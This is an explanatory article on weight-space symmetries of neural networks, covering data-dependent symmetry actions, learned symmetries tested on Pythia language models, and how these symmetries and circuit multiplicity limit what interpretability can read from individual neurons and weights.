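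### Ensembles of image classifiers

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, and usually each one has to be trained. Zhao and colleagues proposed using the group action to make an ensemble from a single trained network, without further training. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their classifier had a convolutional layer, a pooling layer and two fully connected layers with a leaky ReLU in between. They transformed the two fully connected layers with matrices g = I + εM, where M is a random 32 × 32 matrix and ε sets the size of the change. The ensemble's prediction was the class that the transformed networks predicted most often.

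They compared this ensemble with four others, each made by a different random transformation:

- V becomes gV and U becomes Ug⁻¹, which would be an exact symmetry if the activation were linear.
- V becomes gV, and U is multiplied by I + εD, where D is a random diagonal matrix.
- V becomes gV, and U is multiplied by a randomly shuffled copy of the compensating matrix.
- V is multiplied by a matrix partway between the identity and a random permutation, and U by its inverse.

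The ensemble built with the compensating matrix kept the original accuracy for small ε and lost less accuracy than the others for larger ε.

The researchers also attacked the classifiers with adversarial examples, images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, changing every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the loss. Against this attack, the compensated ensemble consistently did better than the four random ones at various attack strengths. Projected gradient descent is a stronger attack because it takes many smaller steps, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Against it, the ensemble had a negligible effect on robustness.

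The experiment did not test the action built from R_z. It used the compensating matrix

σ(H)σ(gH)†

where H is what the hidden units receive from the current inputs and † denotes the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. For a single input, this is the rule that chooses the smallest outgoing weights, which is not a group action. More importantly, the researchers placed the matrix inside the activation, so the program recomputed it from H whenever new images came in. The transformed classifiers had no fixed outgoing weights.

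If the compensation were exact for every image, each transformed classifier would give the same outputs as the original, even on attacked images, and the ensemble would be exactly as accurate and as vulnerable as the original classifier. Any difference must therefore come from errors in the compensation. Such errors are likely when the program processes more than 32 images at once, because one 32 × 32 matrix generally cannot restore the activities for all of them. Each prediction would also depend on which other images were in the batch.

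The recomputation also gave the compensated ensemble an advantage over the random ones in the accuracy comparison, because it refitted the outgoing weights to reproduce the original activities on the test images. To test whether the action yields useful new networks, one would have to choose an input x, compute gV and UR_aR_b⁻¹ once, and measure the accuracy of those fixed weights on other images.

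## 2023 to 2026: from one input to a batch, and to pretrained models

The rotation-based action of GLₕ preserves the output on a single input, but a network usually has to give correct outputs on many inputs. In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues published a group action that preserves the output on k chosen inputs, for any k smaller than the number of hidden units. They also trained neural networks to find such actions, and tested some of the results on two pretrained language models.

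### Two inputs are too many for GLₕ

Let the k chosen inputs be the columns of a matrix X. Each hidden unit then has a list of k activities, one for each input. If the network has one output, the list of its values on the k inputs is the sum of the units' lists, each multiplied by that unit's outgoing weight. After a change to V, some choice of outgoing weights restores the old output list only if that list is a weighted sum of the units' new lists.

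With one input, each list is a single number, so one non-zero activity is enough. With two inputs, all the lists can be proportional to one another. In their 2022 paper, Zhao and colleagues give an example with two logistic units:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 receives | −1.386 | −0.405 |
| Unit 2 receives | −0.405 | 1.386 |
| Activity of unit 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Activity of unit 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

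The numbers that the units receive form a matrix with determinant −2.09, so it has full rank. The logistic function turns it into a matrix of activities that is singular, with determinant 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0. Each unit is twice as active on input 2 as on input 1, so the output on input 2 is twice the output on input 1, whatever the outgoing weights are.

This rules out every action of GL₂ that turns V into gV and preserves both outputs, no matter what it does to U. For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the incoming weights are (ln 3, 0) and (0, ln 3), and the outgoing weights are 1. The output is 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 on both inputs. Some invertible g turns these incoming weights into those in the table, and then the two outputs can be equal only if both are zero, whatever the outgoing weights. Extra hidden units don't help, because a third unit could receive −2.197 and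 −1.386, giving it activities of 0.1 and 0.2.

The 2022 paper has similar examples for tanh and leaky ReLU. If an activation never lowered the rank, the old construction would extend to any k up to h. We could send k lists of activities through the first k coordinate vectors, instead of one list through e₁. This would still fail with more inputs than hidden units, because h lists can't produce every list of k numbers.

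*Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) gave a batch version, but this version is a group action only if the matrix of new activities is invertible. That requires as many inputs as hidden units, and the table shows that even then the matrix is not invertible for some g. The paper therefore calls the transformation an "approximate symmetry" and uses it to speed up training.

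### Fixing k units and moving the rest

The 2026 action avoids the problem by never changing the incoming weights of a set B of k units whose lists of activities are linearly independent. These units compensate for changes in the other h − k units, which form the set C. V_B and U_B are the incoming and outgoing weights of the units in B, and V_C and U_C are those of the units in C.

The action adds any matrix Q to V_C and any matrix P to U_C, and leaves V_B alone. Let Y = Uσ(VX) be the original outputs. The units in B must now supply whatever the units in C do not, so their new outgoing weights must satisfy

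U_B′σ(V_BX) = Y − U_C′σ(V_C′X)

The matrix σ(V_BX) has k rows and k columns, and it is invertible because the k lists are independent. There is therefore exactly one solution:

U_B′ = (Y − U_C′σ(V_C′X)) σ(V_BX)⁻¹

Since V_B stays the same, so does the matrix that we invert, and no move can make it singular.

The new U_B depends only on Y, V_B and the new weights of the units in C. Adding (P, Q) and (P′, Q′) one after the other, in either order, therefore has the same effect as adding (P + P′, Q + Q′) in one step. Adding zeros changes nothing, and adding (−P, −Q) undoes adding (P, Q). So this is an action of the group of pairs of matrices under addition.

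In the shared example, suppose x = 1 is the only chosen input and unit 1 compensates for unit 2. Changing the second incoming weight from ln 9 to ln 4 lowers the activity of unit 2 from 0.9 to 0.8. To keep the output at x = 1 equal to 1.65, the first outgoing weight must satisfy 0.75u₁ + 0.8 = 1.65, so it rises from 1 to about 1.133. The output at x = −1 then changes from 0.35 to 1.133 × 0.25 + 0.2 ≈ 0.483.

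To preserve the output at both x = 1 and x = −1, we need a third unit. Suppose we add a spare one with incoming weight ln 4 and outgoing weight 0, and then raise its outgoing weight to 1. Units 1 and 2 must compensate on both inputs:

0.75u₁ + 0.9u₂ = 1.65 − 0.8

0.25u₁ + 0.1u₂ = 0.35 − 0.2

The solution is u₁ = ⅓ and u₂ = ⅔. The next table compares these networks.

| Preserved inputs | V | U | f(1) | f(−1) | f(2) |
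|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | (ln 3, ln 9) | (1, 1) | 1.65 | 0.35 | 1.888 |
| 1 | (ln 3, ln 4) | (1.133, 1) | 1.65 | 0.483 | 1.961 |
| 1 and −1 | (ln 3, ln 9, ln 4) | (⅓, ⅔, 1) | 1.65 | 0.35 | 1.900 |

Each choice of B gives a different action, and combining these actions reaches more weight settings. With x = 1 as the only chosen input, two moves can connect the shared example to any other two-unit logistic network that outputs 1.65 at x = 1, such as the one with V = (ln 4, ln 17/3) and U = (1, 1). The first move changes the incoming weight of unit 2 to ln 17/3, and unit 1 compensates, which changes u₁ to 1.067. The second move gives unit 1 its target weights, ln 4 and 1, and unit 2 compensates. Both moves keep the output at x = 1 equal to 1.65, so u₂ must end at its target value of 1. Moves with different compensating units generally don't commute, so together they don't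 form another additive group.

### How the freedom shrinks as data grow

The formula for U_B′ also gives the dimension of the fibre for the k inputs. Wherever the lists of the units in B are independent, we can choose all of V and U_C freely, and these choices determine U_B. The fibre therefore has dimension

hn + m(h − k)

The action changes only V_C and U_C freely, so its orbits have dimension (h − k)(m + n). The fibre has kn more dimensions than an orbit, one for each incoming weight of the compensating units. For example, with h = 10, n = 3, m = 1 and k = 4, the fibre has 36 dimensions and each orbit has 24.

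For one input, the new action can reach more weights than GLₕ can. In the same ten-unit network, the fibre has 39 dimensions. The orbits of GLₕ have 30 dimensions for typical weights, and those of the new action have 36.

Counting equations, as for a single input, gives the same dimension for the fibre, which is the h(n + m) weights minus the mk equations. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved a general version of this count for networks of any architecture with smooth activations. If a network has one output and more weights than data points, the weights that fit the data exactly form a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of data points. With several outputs, each data point removes as many dimensions as there are outputs.

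Cooper's theorem allows for an arbitrarily small change to the targets first, and for the possibility that no weights fit at all. Both qualifications matter for the shared example, because every logistic network without biases satisfies f(1) + f(−1) = 2f(0). Preserving the output at 1 and −1 therefore preserves it at 0, so adding 0 as a third input removes no further dimension. A slight change to the three targets will usually break this equation, and then no such network fits them.

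For typical weights and inputs, though, every new data point removes one dimension per output until none are left. In the ten-unit logistic network, which has 40 weights, this gives:

| Number of inputs | Dimension of the fibre | Dimension of the batch action's orbits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 36 |
| 4 | 36 | 24 |
| 9 | 31 | 4 |
| 10 | 30 | 0 |
| 25 | 15 | – |
| 40 | 0 | – |

The batch action is no longer available at ten inputs, because every unit has to compensate and none is left to move. The data still do not determine the weights at that point, because the fibre has 30 dimensions.

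At 40 inputs, no other weights close to the original ones fit the same outputs, but weights further away might still fit them while computing a different function. Sontag's *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification* gives a number of inputs that is enough to rule this out. If a model has r parameters and its output is an analytic function of the parameters and the inputs, as in a logistic network, then for almost every choice of 2r + 1 inputs, any two parameter settings that give the same outputs on those inputs give the same outputs on every input. For some models, no smaller number is enough.

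For the ten-unit network, 81 random inputs are therefore enough, and for the shared example, nine are. Any two-unit network that matches the shared example on nine such inputs computes the same function, so by the uniqueness theorems it is either the original or its swapped copy. As the batch grows, the fibre shrinks from the large sets found for small batches to the finite sets found in the 1990s.

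ReLU networks keep their rescaling freedom however much data there is. For the architectures covered by Grillo and Montúfar's theorem, a suitable finite batch removes all other continuous freedom at the best weight settings. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) provides testable conditions for whether a particular finite sample determines the weights locally, apart from such rescalings.

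Real data can leave more freedom than the count suggests. Beiser and colleagues queried their 512-unit network with 60,000 images. This gave 600,000 equations, more than the network had parameters, yet the students' weights were still wrong. One reason is that the students matched the outputs only approximately. Another is that images are not typical inputs in the sense of these theorems. For example, if a pixel is black in every image, the weights from that pixel don't affect any output, so more such images don't help to determine them.

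### Breaking a symmetry into small pieces

Changing one entry of P or Q affects one unit in C and the outgoing weights of the k units in B. The batch action therefore consists of moves that each involve at most k + 1 units. Zhao and colleagues proved that a much larger class of transformations breaks into moves of this size. The theorem applies to a transformation of the weights under these conditions:

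- The activation is smooth, and there are more hidden units than chosen inputs.
- The transformation is the last member of a smooth family that starts with the identity. Every member has a smooth inverse and preserves the outputs on the chosen inputs.
- All members act where the lists of activities of k particular units are independent, and leave the weights unchanged outside one closed and bounded part of that region.

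The transformation is then a composition of finitely many simpler ones. Each changes at most k + 1 hidden units and preserves their combined contribution to the outputs on the k chosen inputs. With one chosen input, each simpler transformation changes at most two units, even in a network with thousands.

The proof describes each weight setting by Y, V and U_C instead of U and V. The transformation leaves Y unchanged, so it changes only the entries of V and U_C. Zhao and colleagues divide the family into steps so small that they can change these entries one at a time without losing invertibility. Changing one entry affects only the unit it belongs to and the outgoing weights of the k compensating units.

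The theorem covers only symmetries that leave all weights outside a bounded region unchanged. This excludes some familiar symmetries, such as swapping two units, which can change weights at any distance from the origin. It also excludes the batch action, although the formula for that action shows how to break it into small moves. The theorem does not apply to ReLU, which is not smooth, or to data sets with at least as many inputs as hidden units. It also gives no limit on the number of moves.

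Symmetries of small networks can also give symmetries of larger ones. If the rest of a network depends on some weights only through the output of a subnetwork, any symmetry of that subnetwork is a symmetry of the whole. The condition is easy to violate. For example, if a ReLU unit feeds two outputs and we double its incoming weights but halve only its first outgoing weight, the first output stays the same but the unit's contribution to the second doubles.

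### Learning symmetries from small steps

For many architectures, nobody has a formula like the one for the batch action. *Symmetry Discovery in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a 2024 workshop paper by Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, proposed finding symmetries automatically from their infinitesimal form, which describes how the weights start to move when the group element moves slightly away from the identity. The 2026 paper develops this idea into two conditions.

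The first condition is that, at every weight setting, the direction in which the weights start to move must leave the chosen outputs unchanged to first order. In the shared example at x = 1, suppose v₂ increases at rate 1 and unit 1 compensates. The contribution of unit 2 grows at the rate σ′(ln 9) = 0.09, so u₁ must change at the rate −0.09/0.75 = −0.12. If this cancellation holds at every point along the path, the output never changes. For a smooth action of a connected group, the condition is necessary and sufficient.

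The other condition ensures that successive moves compose correctly, and checking it only near the identity is not enough. For example, suppose a rule changes a single weight θ to θ + t + t². Near t = 0 it looks like the shift θ + t, which is a group action. But applying the rule twice with t = 1 gives θ + 4, and applying it once with t = 2 gives θ + 6. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare speeds at every group element. If g has moved the weights to θ′, a slight further change to g must move them with the same speed and direction as if they had started at θ′. The example rule fails because its speed is 1 at t = 0 but 3 at t = 1.

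The researchers trained a neural network to satisfy both conditions. It takes a group element and a weight setting and outputs the change to the weights. They subtract its output for the identity element, so the identity never changes the weights. The training loss penalises violations of the two conditions at randomly sampled weights and group elements. A network that never changed the weights would satisfy both conditions, so another penalty keeps the average size of the weight changes close to a target.

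Their main version, called the hybrid objective, also penalises errors when the network composes two full-sized moves. They compared it with a version that checks only full-sized moves. They also proved that if violations of the infinitesimal conditions are small everywhere along the path, the errors in full-sized moves are small too. Training does not guarantee that the violations are small everywhere, because it checks only a sample of points.

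### Tests on small networks

As a check, the researchers first looked for known symmetries, using a simpler method that considers only directions that are linear functions of the weights plus a constant. The output condition then becomes a system of linear equations whose solutions are the symmetry directions. The number of symmetries was not specified in advance. The method found four dimensions for a linear network with two hidden units, as expected for GL₂, and eight for one with two hidden layers of that width. In ReLU networks with three, six and eight hidden units, it found one rescaling direction per unit. Exact arithmetic confirmed all the results.

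The trained neural network also learned a rescaling in a ReLU network with four hidden units. The rescaling changed the weights by about 3.7%, and the output error was below 0.09% of the typical output size in 95% of tests. Three of five training runs met all the accuracy limits that the researchers set beforehand.

For data-dependent symmetries, they chose a batch, transformed the weights, and then evaluated the transformed weights on fresh inputs. The next table gives errors relative to the typical output size. In a typical training run, 95% of tests had errors below the value shown.

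| Activation | Chosen inputs | Typical weight change | Error on chosen inputs | Error on fresh inputs | Runs within all limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 12% | 0.0045% | 11% | 5 of 5 |
| Logistic | 2 | 6.4% | 0.011% | 1.1% | 4 of 5 |
| tanh | 24 | 1.5% | 0.081% | 0.36% | 2 of 5 |
| GELU | 24 | 1.5% | 0.092% | 0.55% | 2 of 5 |

The error of the one-input logistic symmetry is about 2,500 times larger on fresh inputs, while the tanh symmetry's error is only about four times larger. The tanh weights moved much less and had to preserve many more outputs, so the table doesn't show which difference matters more.

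The logistic tests used one moving unit and one or two compensating units. The batch action gives an exact formula for this case, which the researchers withheld from training. With one input, composing two learned moves gave an error of 0.037% of the distance moved, compared with 0.306% for the version that checked only full-sized moves.

The tanh network is a harder test because it has two hidden layers of 16 units and the researchers changed only the first and last weight matrices, so the moves must coordinate weights that are not in neighbouring layers. Such moves exist near typical weights because the two matrices contain 96 weights, while keeping both outputs fixed on 24 inputs gives only 48 equations. The learned moves changed the outputs much less than random moves of similar size. But most training runs missed at least one accuracy limit, so the method found only approximate symmetries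 here.

The researchers also tested whether searching in a small subnetwork helps, using a ReLU network with 88 weights. One search used only the ten weights attached to a single hidden unit, and the other used all 88. For moves of similar size, the smaller search gave 5.8 times less error in the output of the whole network. The searches also had different training targets, so the number of weights may not explain the whole difference.

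### Tests on pretrained language models

Pythia is a family of openly available language models. Each model contains many feedforward blocks, which are two-layer networks with GELU activations and biases. Zhao and colleagues edited one such block in Pythia-160M and one in Pythia-1B, which have about 160 million and one billion parameters.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a feedforward block, each token position counts as one input. For Pythia-1B, the researchers chose a 16-token passage, so k was 16. The learned action changed the incoming weights and bias of one hidden unit, and the outgoing weights of 16 others changed to compensate. The researchers trained the action to preserve the combined contribution of these 17 units at the 16 positions. Then they put the new weights into the full model and measured how much its logits changed, the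 scores from which it computes the probability of each possible next token.

They compared the learned changes with exact compensation calculated by formula, with random changes of similar size, and with the learned changes to the incoming weights alone. For Pythia-160M, they used an eight-token passage. The next table gives the change in the logits on the chosen passage, in millionths of their overall size.

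| Change to the weights | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.88 | 1.50 |
| Exact formula | 0.84 | 1.41 |
| Learned, without compensation | 1.84 | 73.5 |
| Random | 3.09 | 193 |

In Pythia-1B, the learned action changed the logits about 129 times less than random changes did. Removing the compensation made the change 49 times larger, even though fewer weights moved. In Pythia-160M, the learned action changed the logits only about 3.5 times less than random changes did, but rounding limits this comparison. The exact formula would not change the logits at all in perfect arithmetic, so the 0.84 millionths measured for it come from rounding, and the effect of the random changes was less than four times as large.

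The changes to the weights were very small. In Pythia-1B, the selected weights moved by a median of 0.069%, and even random changes of this size altered the logits by only about 0.0007. The experiment therefore shows accurate compensation close to the original weights. It does not show that a language model's weights can move far without changing its outputs, although the exact batch action allows large moves.

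The researchers also ran the edited Pythia-1B on other text. The logits changed by 21 millionths on the continuation of the chosen passage and by 22 millionths on new articles, about 14 and 15 times as much as on the passage itself.

The same compensation works for larger batches, but the block's width limits their size. Each feedforward block in Pythia-1B has 8,192 hidden units, so the batch action can preserve its output at no more than 8,191 token positions while still moving at least one unit. By comparison, the model was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

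## Since 2022: what can still be read from weights and neurons

People who interpret trained networks usually make claims about particular weights, units or directions. Such a claim describes the function only if it holds in every equivalent network. The next table shows whether five common claims still hold after the changes described so far, for units that the network needs.

| Claim | Relabelling | Sign flips (tanh) | Rescaling (ReLU) | Linear mixing (linear networks) | Spare units (tanh) | Data-dependent changes |
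|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unit 7 does this" | Holds for some unit | Holds up to sign | Holds up to scale | Fails | Holds for some unit, up to sign | Fails |
| "This weight is large" | Holds for some unit | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds for incoming weights only | Fails |
| "This weight is positive" | Holds for some unit | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| "These two units work against each other" | Holds for some pair | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds for totals over duplicates | Fails |
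| "This direction carries a feature" | Holds after adjustment | Holds after adjustment | Holds after adjustment | Holds after adjustment | Holds after adjustment | Fails on new inputs |

The fourth claim is a version of "these two units interact". With one hidden layer, the units' contributions add up, so removing two units always changes the output by the sum of their separate effects. Two units can at most push the output in opposite directions.

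Linear mixing limits what can be read from weights and neurons more than any other exact symmetry. The linear version of the shared example computes the same function with V = (ln 27, 0) and U = (1, 5), where the second unit contributes nothing to the output. Data-dependent changes can be just as limiting in a logistic network, because they can give the shared example almost any incoming weights without changing f(1).

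A direction is a weighted sum of the hidden activities that tracks some property of the input. After linear mixing of the activities, a direction for that property still exists, because new weights in the sum can undo the mixing. But the angle between two directions can change. Suppose the sums a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂ of two ReLU activities track two properties. Their directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles. If we double the first unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights, the directions for the same properties become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), which are 127 degrees apart.

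For any property of the inputs in a small batch, there is a direction in the units' activities that tracks it. This is because if k units have linearly independent activities on k inputs, a weighted sum of those activities can take any chosen values on those inputs. A direction that fits the batch is therefore evidence of a feature only if it also tracks the property on new inputs.

### Quantities that survive

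For a ReLU unit with one output, the product of the outgoing weight and the length of the incoming weight vector survives rescaling:

u·max(0, v·x) = u|v|·max(0, (v/|v|)·x)

The unit's contribution depends only on this product and on the direction of v. In the ReLU version of the shared example, the second incoming weight is twice the first. Multiplying the first by 4 and dividing the same unit's outgoing weight by 4 makes the first incoming weight larger than the second, but the products stay at 1.10 and 2.20.

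With several inputs and outputs, the matrix uⱼvⱼᵀ replaces this product. Each entry is an incoming weight of unit j times an outgoing one, so rescaling and the sign flips of tanh networks cancel. Linear mixing changes the individual matrices but preserves their sum, UV.

The same reasoning applies to the query and key weights of transformers, where only the product of the two matrices matters. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar freedom between the value weights, which determine what information an attention head passes on, and the output weights that follow them. Unlike the product matrices, a single coordinate of a query or value vector therefore has no fixed meaning. The survey also describes this freedom in low-rank adaptation, a common way of fine-tuning a model by adding a product of two small matrices to its weights.

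A quantity can be unchanged by the symmetries without being important. For example, a ReLU unit can have a large u|v| and still contribute nothing, because it is off for all realistic inputs. The average size of the unit's contribution, u·max(0, v·x), over real data is also unchanged by rescaling, and it is zero for such a unit.

### Methods that allow for the symmetries

Several recent methods avoid reading raw weights, or change the network so that raw weights are easier to compare. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) covers methods that use the weights of trained networks as data, for example to merge models or generate new weights, and argues that such methods must account for symmetry. For example, a method can apply the same function to each unit's weights and add up the results, so that the order of the units does not matter. If the function receives uⱼvⱼᵀ instead of the separate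 weights, rescaling does not matter either. This helps compare networks but does not explain what any unit does.

*The Loss Kernel* (2025) compares inputs instead of weights. The method samples many weight settings near the trained one and records how the loss on each input varies. If the losses on two inputs tend to rise and fall together, the network probably processes those inputs in similar ways. This avoids choosing individual weights to interpret. Relabelling the hidden units doesn't affect the result, but rescaling their weights can, even when the network's output stays the same. For example, we can multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing the output. But if the sampling adds equal noise to all weights, noise in that unit's outgoing weights then affects the output ten times as much.

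Even with the known symmetries removed, the weights could still change in some directions without affecting the output. *From Global to Local* (2025) distinguishes symmetries that hold throughout weight space from freedom that exists only in some regions or for some data distributions. Always-on units in deeper ReLU networks provide an example of regional freedom.

Another approach is to build networks with fewer symmetries. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes architectures in which a fixed pattern makes hidden units distinguishable. For example, if unit 1 can receive only the first input and unit 2 can receive both, swapping them would usually require a connection that unit 1 lacks. "Unit 1" then has the same position in every trained copy. Removing connections does not prevent ReLU rescaling, because rescaling leaves a missing connection's weight at zero. Fixing one incoming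 weight of each unit at a non-zero value would prevent it. These designs don't help with networks that are already trained, and a unit with a fixed position can still be hard to interpret.

### Why single units might be special

Most interpretation of units assumes that the axes of the hidden layer, one for each unit, are better to examine than other directions. The equivariance test supports this assumption, because an activation that acts on each entry separately breaks the freedom to rotate the hidden layer, unless its graph is a straight line. Researchers call such axes a preferred or privileged basis.

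Godfrey and colleagues made the argument precise for ReLU by proving that the matrices that pass the test are exactly those that map the set of positive axes to itself. Conversely, if all these matrices preserve some finite set of rays, every ray in it lies along an axis, in the positive or negative direction. For example, repeatedly doubling the first coordinate sends the ray through (1, 1) to the rays through (2, 1), (4, 1), (8, 1) and so on, so any preserved set containing it would be infinite. The symmetry group therefore determines the axes, whatever the network has learned.

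To test whether this matters in trained networks, they stitched together pairs of networks trained from different random starts. They connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other through a simple map, and trained only that map. If the two networks differed only by relabelling and rescaling, a map restricted to those operations could restore the full accuracy.

The researchers did this for 32 pairs of small image classifiers that averaged 91.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An unrestricted linear map with biases nearly matched the original accuracy. The map that only relabelled and rescaled channels (these networks' counterparts of units) lost less than about 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one ReLU layer. Rank-1 linear maps did significantly worse, despite having almost twice as many adjustable numbers.

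Units in separately trained networks therefore correspond to some extent, but the remaining gap shows that the networks are not simply relabelled and rescaled copies of each other. This evidence about symmetry is indirect, because the two networks in each pair also compute somewhat different functions.

In a second experiment, Godfrey and colleagues tested whether the axes are easier to interpret. They used network dissection, which compares each unit's activity with labelled visual concepts and counts the units that match one. In a standard ResNet-50 image classifier, rotating the hidden activities reduced this count. In a version without ReLU at the layer they examined, rotation did not reduce it. In ConvNeXt, another classifier with no activation function at that point, rotation increased the count.

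This is consistent with the activation making the axes special. However, the models without the activation had far fewer matching units in any basis, so rotation could remove fewer matches. The method also detects only the concepts on its list.

Language models show a similar contrast. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses verbs that agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". They looked for small sets of coordinates that could preserve this behaviour when all other coordinates in the layers under study were fixed at their average values. They needed about 100 times fewer coordinates when they used the hidden units of the feedforward blocks than when they used the blocks' outputs, which have no activation function. With a better method for ranking units, about 200 units reproduced the behaviour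 almost perfectly.

That made units about as efficient as the features of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break hidden activity into simpler parts. Arora and colleagues suggest that the activation explains the units' advantage over the blocks' outputs. The hidden layers also have 3.5 times as many coordinates as the outputs, which may explain part of the advantage.

### A preferred basis need not be meaningful

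The symmetry argument singles out the axes of individual units but doesn't guarantee that each unit represents a single quantity. Suppose a task depends on two quantities p and q, with p ≥ |q|, and two ReLU units receive p + q and p − q. At p = 3 and q = 1, their activities are 4 and 2. Half the sum of the activities is p and half the difference is q, so each quantity corresponds to a direction that combines both units rather than to a single unit.

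Both units are on for all these inputs, so linear mixing applies. Units that receive p and p + q could therefore give the same outputs. The axes are special only if the inputs turn the units on and off or otherwise reach the curved part of the activation.

According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a unit may respond to several unrelated things because the network's features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with its units. Another possible reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles.

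Changing the activation function can make neurons easier to interpret without revealing what the other directions contain. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises an experiment in which a new activation raised the share of readily understandable neurons from 35% to 60%. One proposed explanation is that the change made features aligned with neurons easy to see, but made those that remained in directions between neurons harder to notice.

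In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had been too pessimistic about neurons. Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B looked at neuron "poles", the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the audit found that nearly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Each neuron in this model multiplies two numbers, one of which can have either sign. Negating the incoming weights for that number and the neuron's outgoing weights swaps the poles but leaves the output unchanged, so it is arbitrary which pole is called positive.

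An earlier project of Cammarata's at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns against comparing the two figures directly. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL as about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose. He also argued that a partial account of each neuron may miss what neurons do together. High scores for neurons don't show that the axes are special, since random directions might also score highly. Godfrey and colleagues made that comparison for image classifiers with their rotation test.

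In a follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promoted the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron was active did not mention John. Someone who looks only at a neuron's incoming weights or activity can therefore miss a role that its outgoing weights reveal.

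In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) described neurons as sparse, meaning that few matter at any one time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) extended their sparsity test from one model to 23. The test measures how many neurons a model must keep for each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the required share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore need a much longer explanation, even if single neurons are readable.

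### Many explanations for one set of weights

So far, the uncertainty has come from different weights that compute the same function. But even if we know every weight exactly, one trained network can have several explanations that pass the same tests.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check large numbers of explanations one by one. The main example was a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

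They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that can do the task alone. They deleted everything outside each candidate circuit and checked whether what remained still gave the correct answers. Of all possible circuits, 85 always did. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each of these 85 circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' activities. They found 45,543 interpretations, an average of 536 per circuit.

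They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of units that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm and made the corresponding change to the units' activities. A match was perfect if the two outputs always agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

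As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

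Symmetry does not cause this abundance, because relabelling or rescaling a ReLU network turns each circuit into a matching circuit in the new network and leaves the number of circuits unchanged. But redundancy can produce both problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is "A or B", so either unit alone reproduces the output. Preferring the smallest circuit does not resolve the ambiguity, because A and B are equally small.

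Testing interventions on single units helps here. If the input is 0 and we set B to 1, the full network outputs 1. A circuit with only A outputs 0, so it fails the test. The same test rules out the circuit with only B, which leaves the circuit with both units. Many explanations can therefore result from a test that is too weak.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether explanations have to be unique. Several explanations may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a network, but their results show that the usual tests are not enough to learn which algorithm it uses. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

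Researchers have since looked for the same problem in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two explanations of how a model identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Both achieve perfect accuracy but share only 4.1% of their combined parts.

Circuits with different parts can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits looked different, but connections from one circuit generally also helped with the tokens used to find the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal activity between common and rare tokens also left the computation intact.

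To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules that required different components. The tests detected the difference. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits obtained through different but defensible choices of analysis were not interchangeable in function. Whether two circuits amount to one explanation therefore has to be tested case by case.

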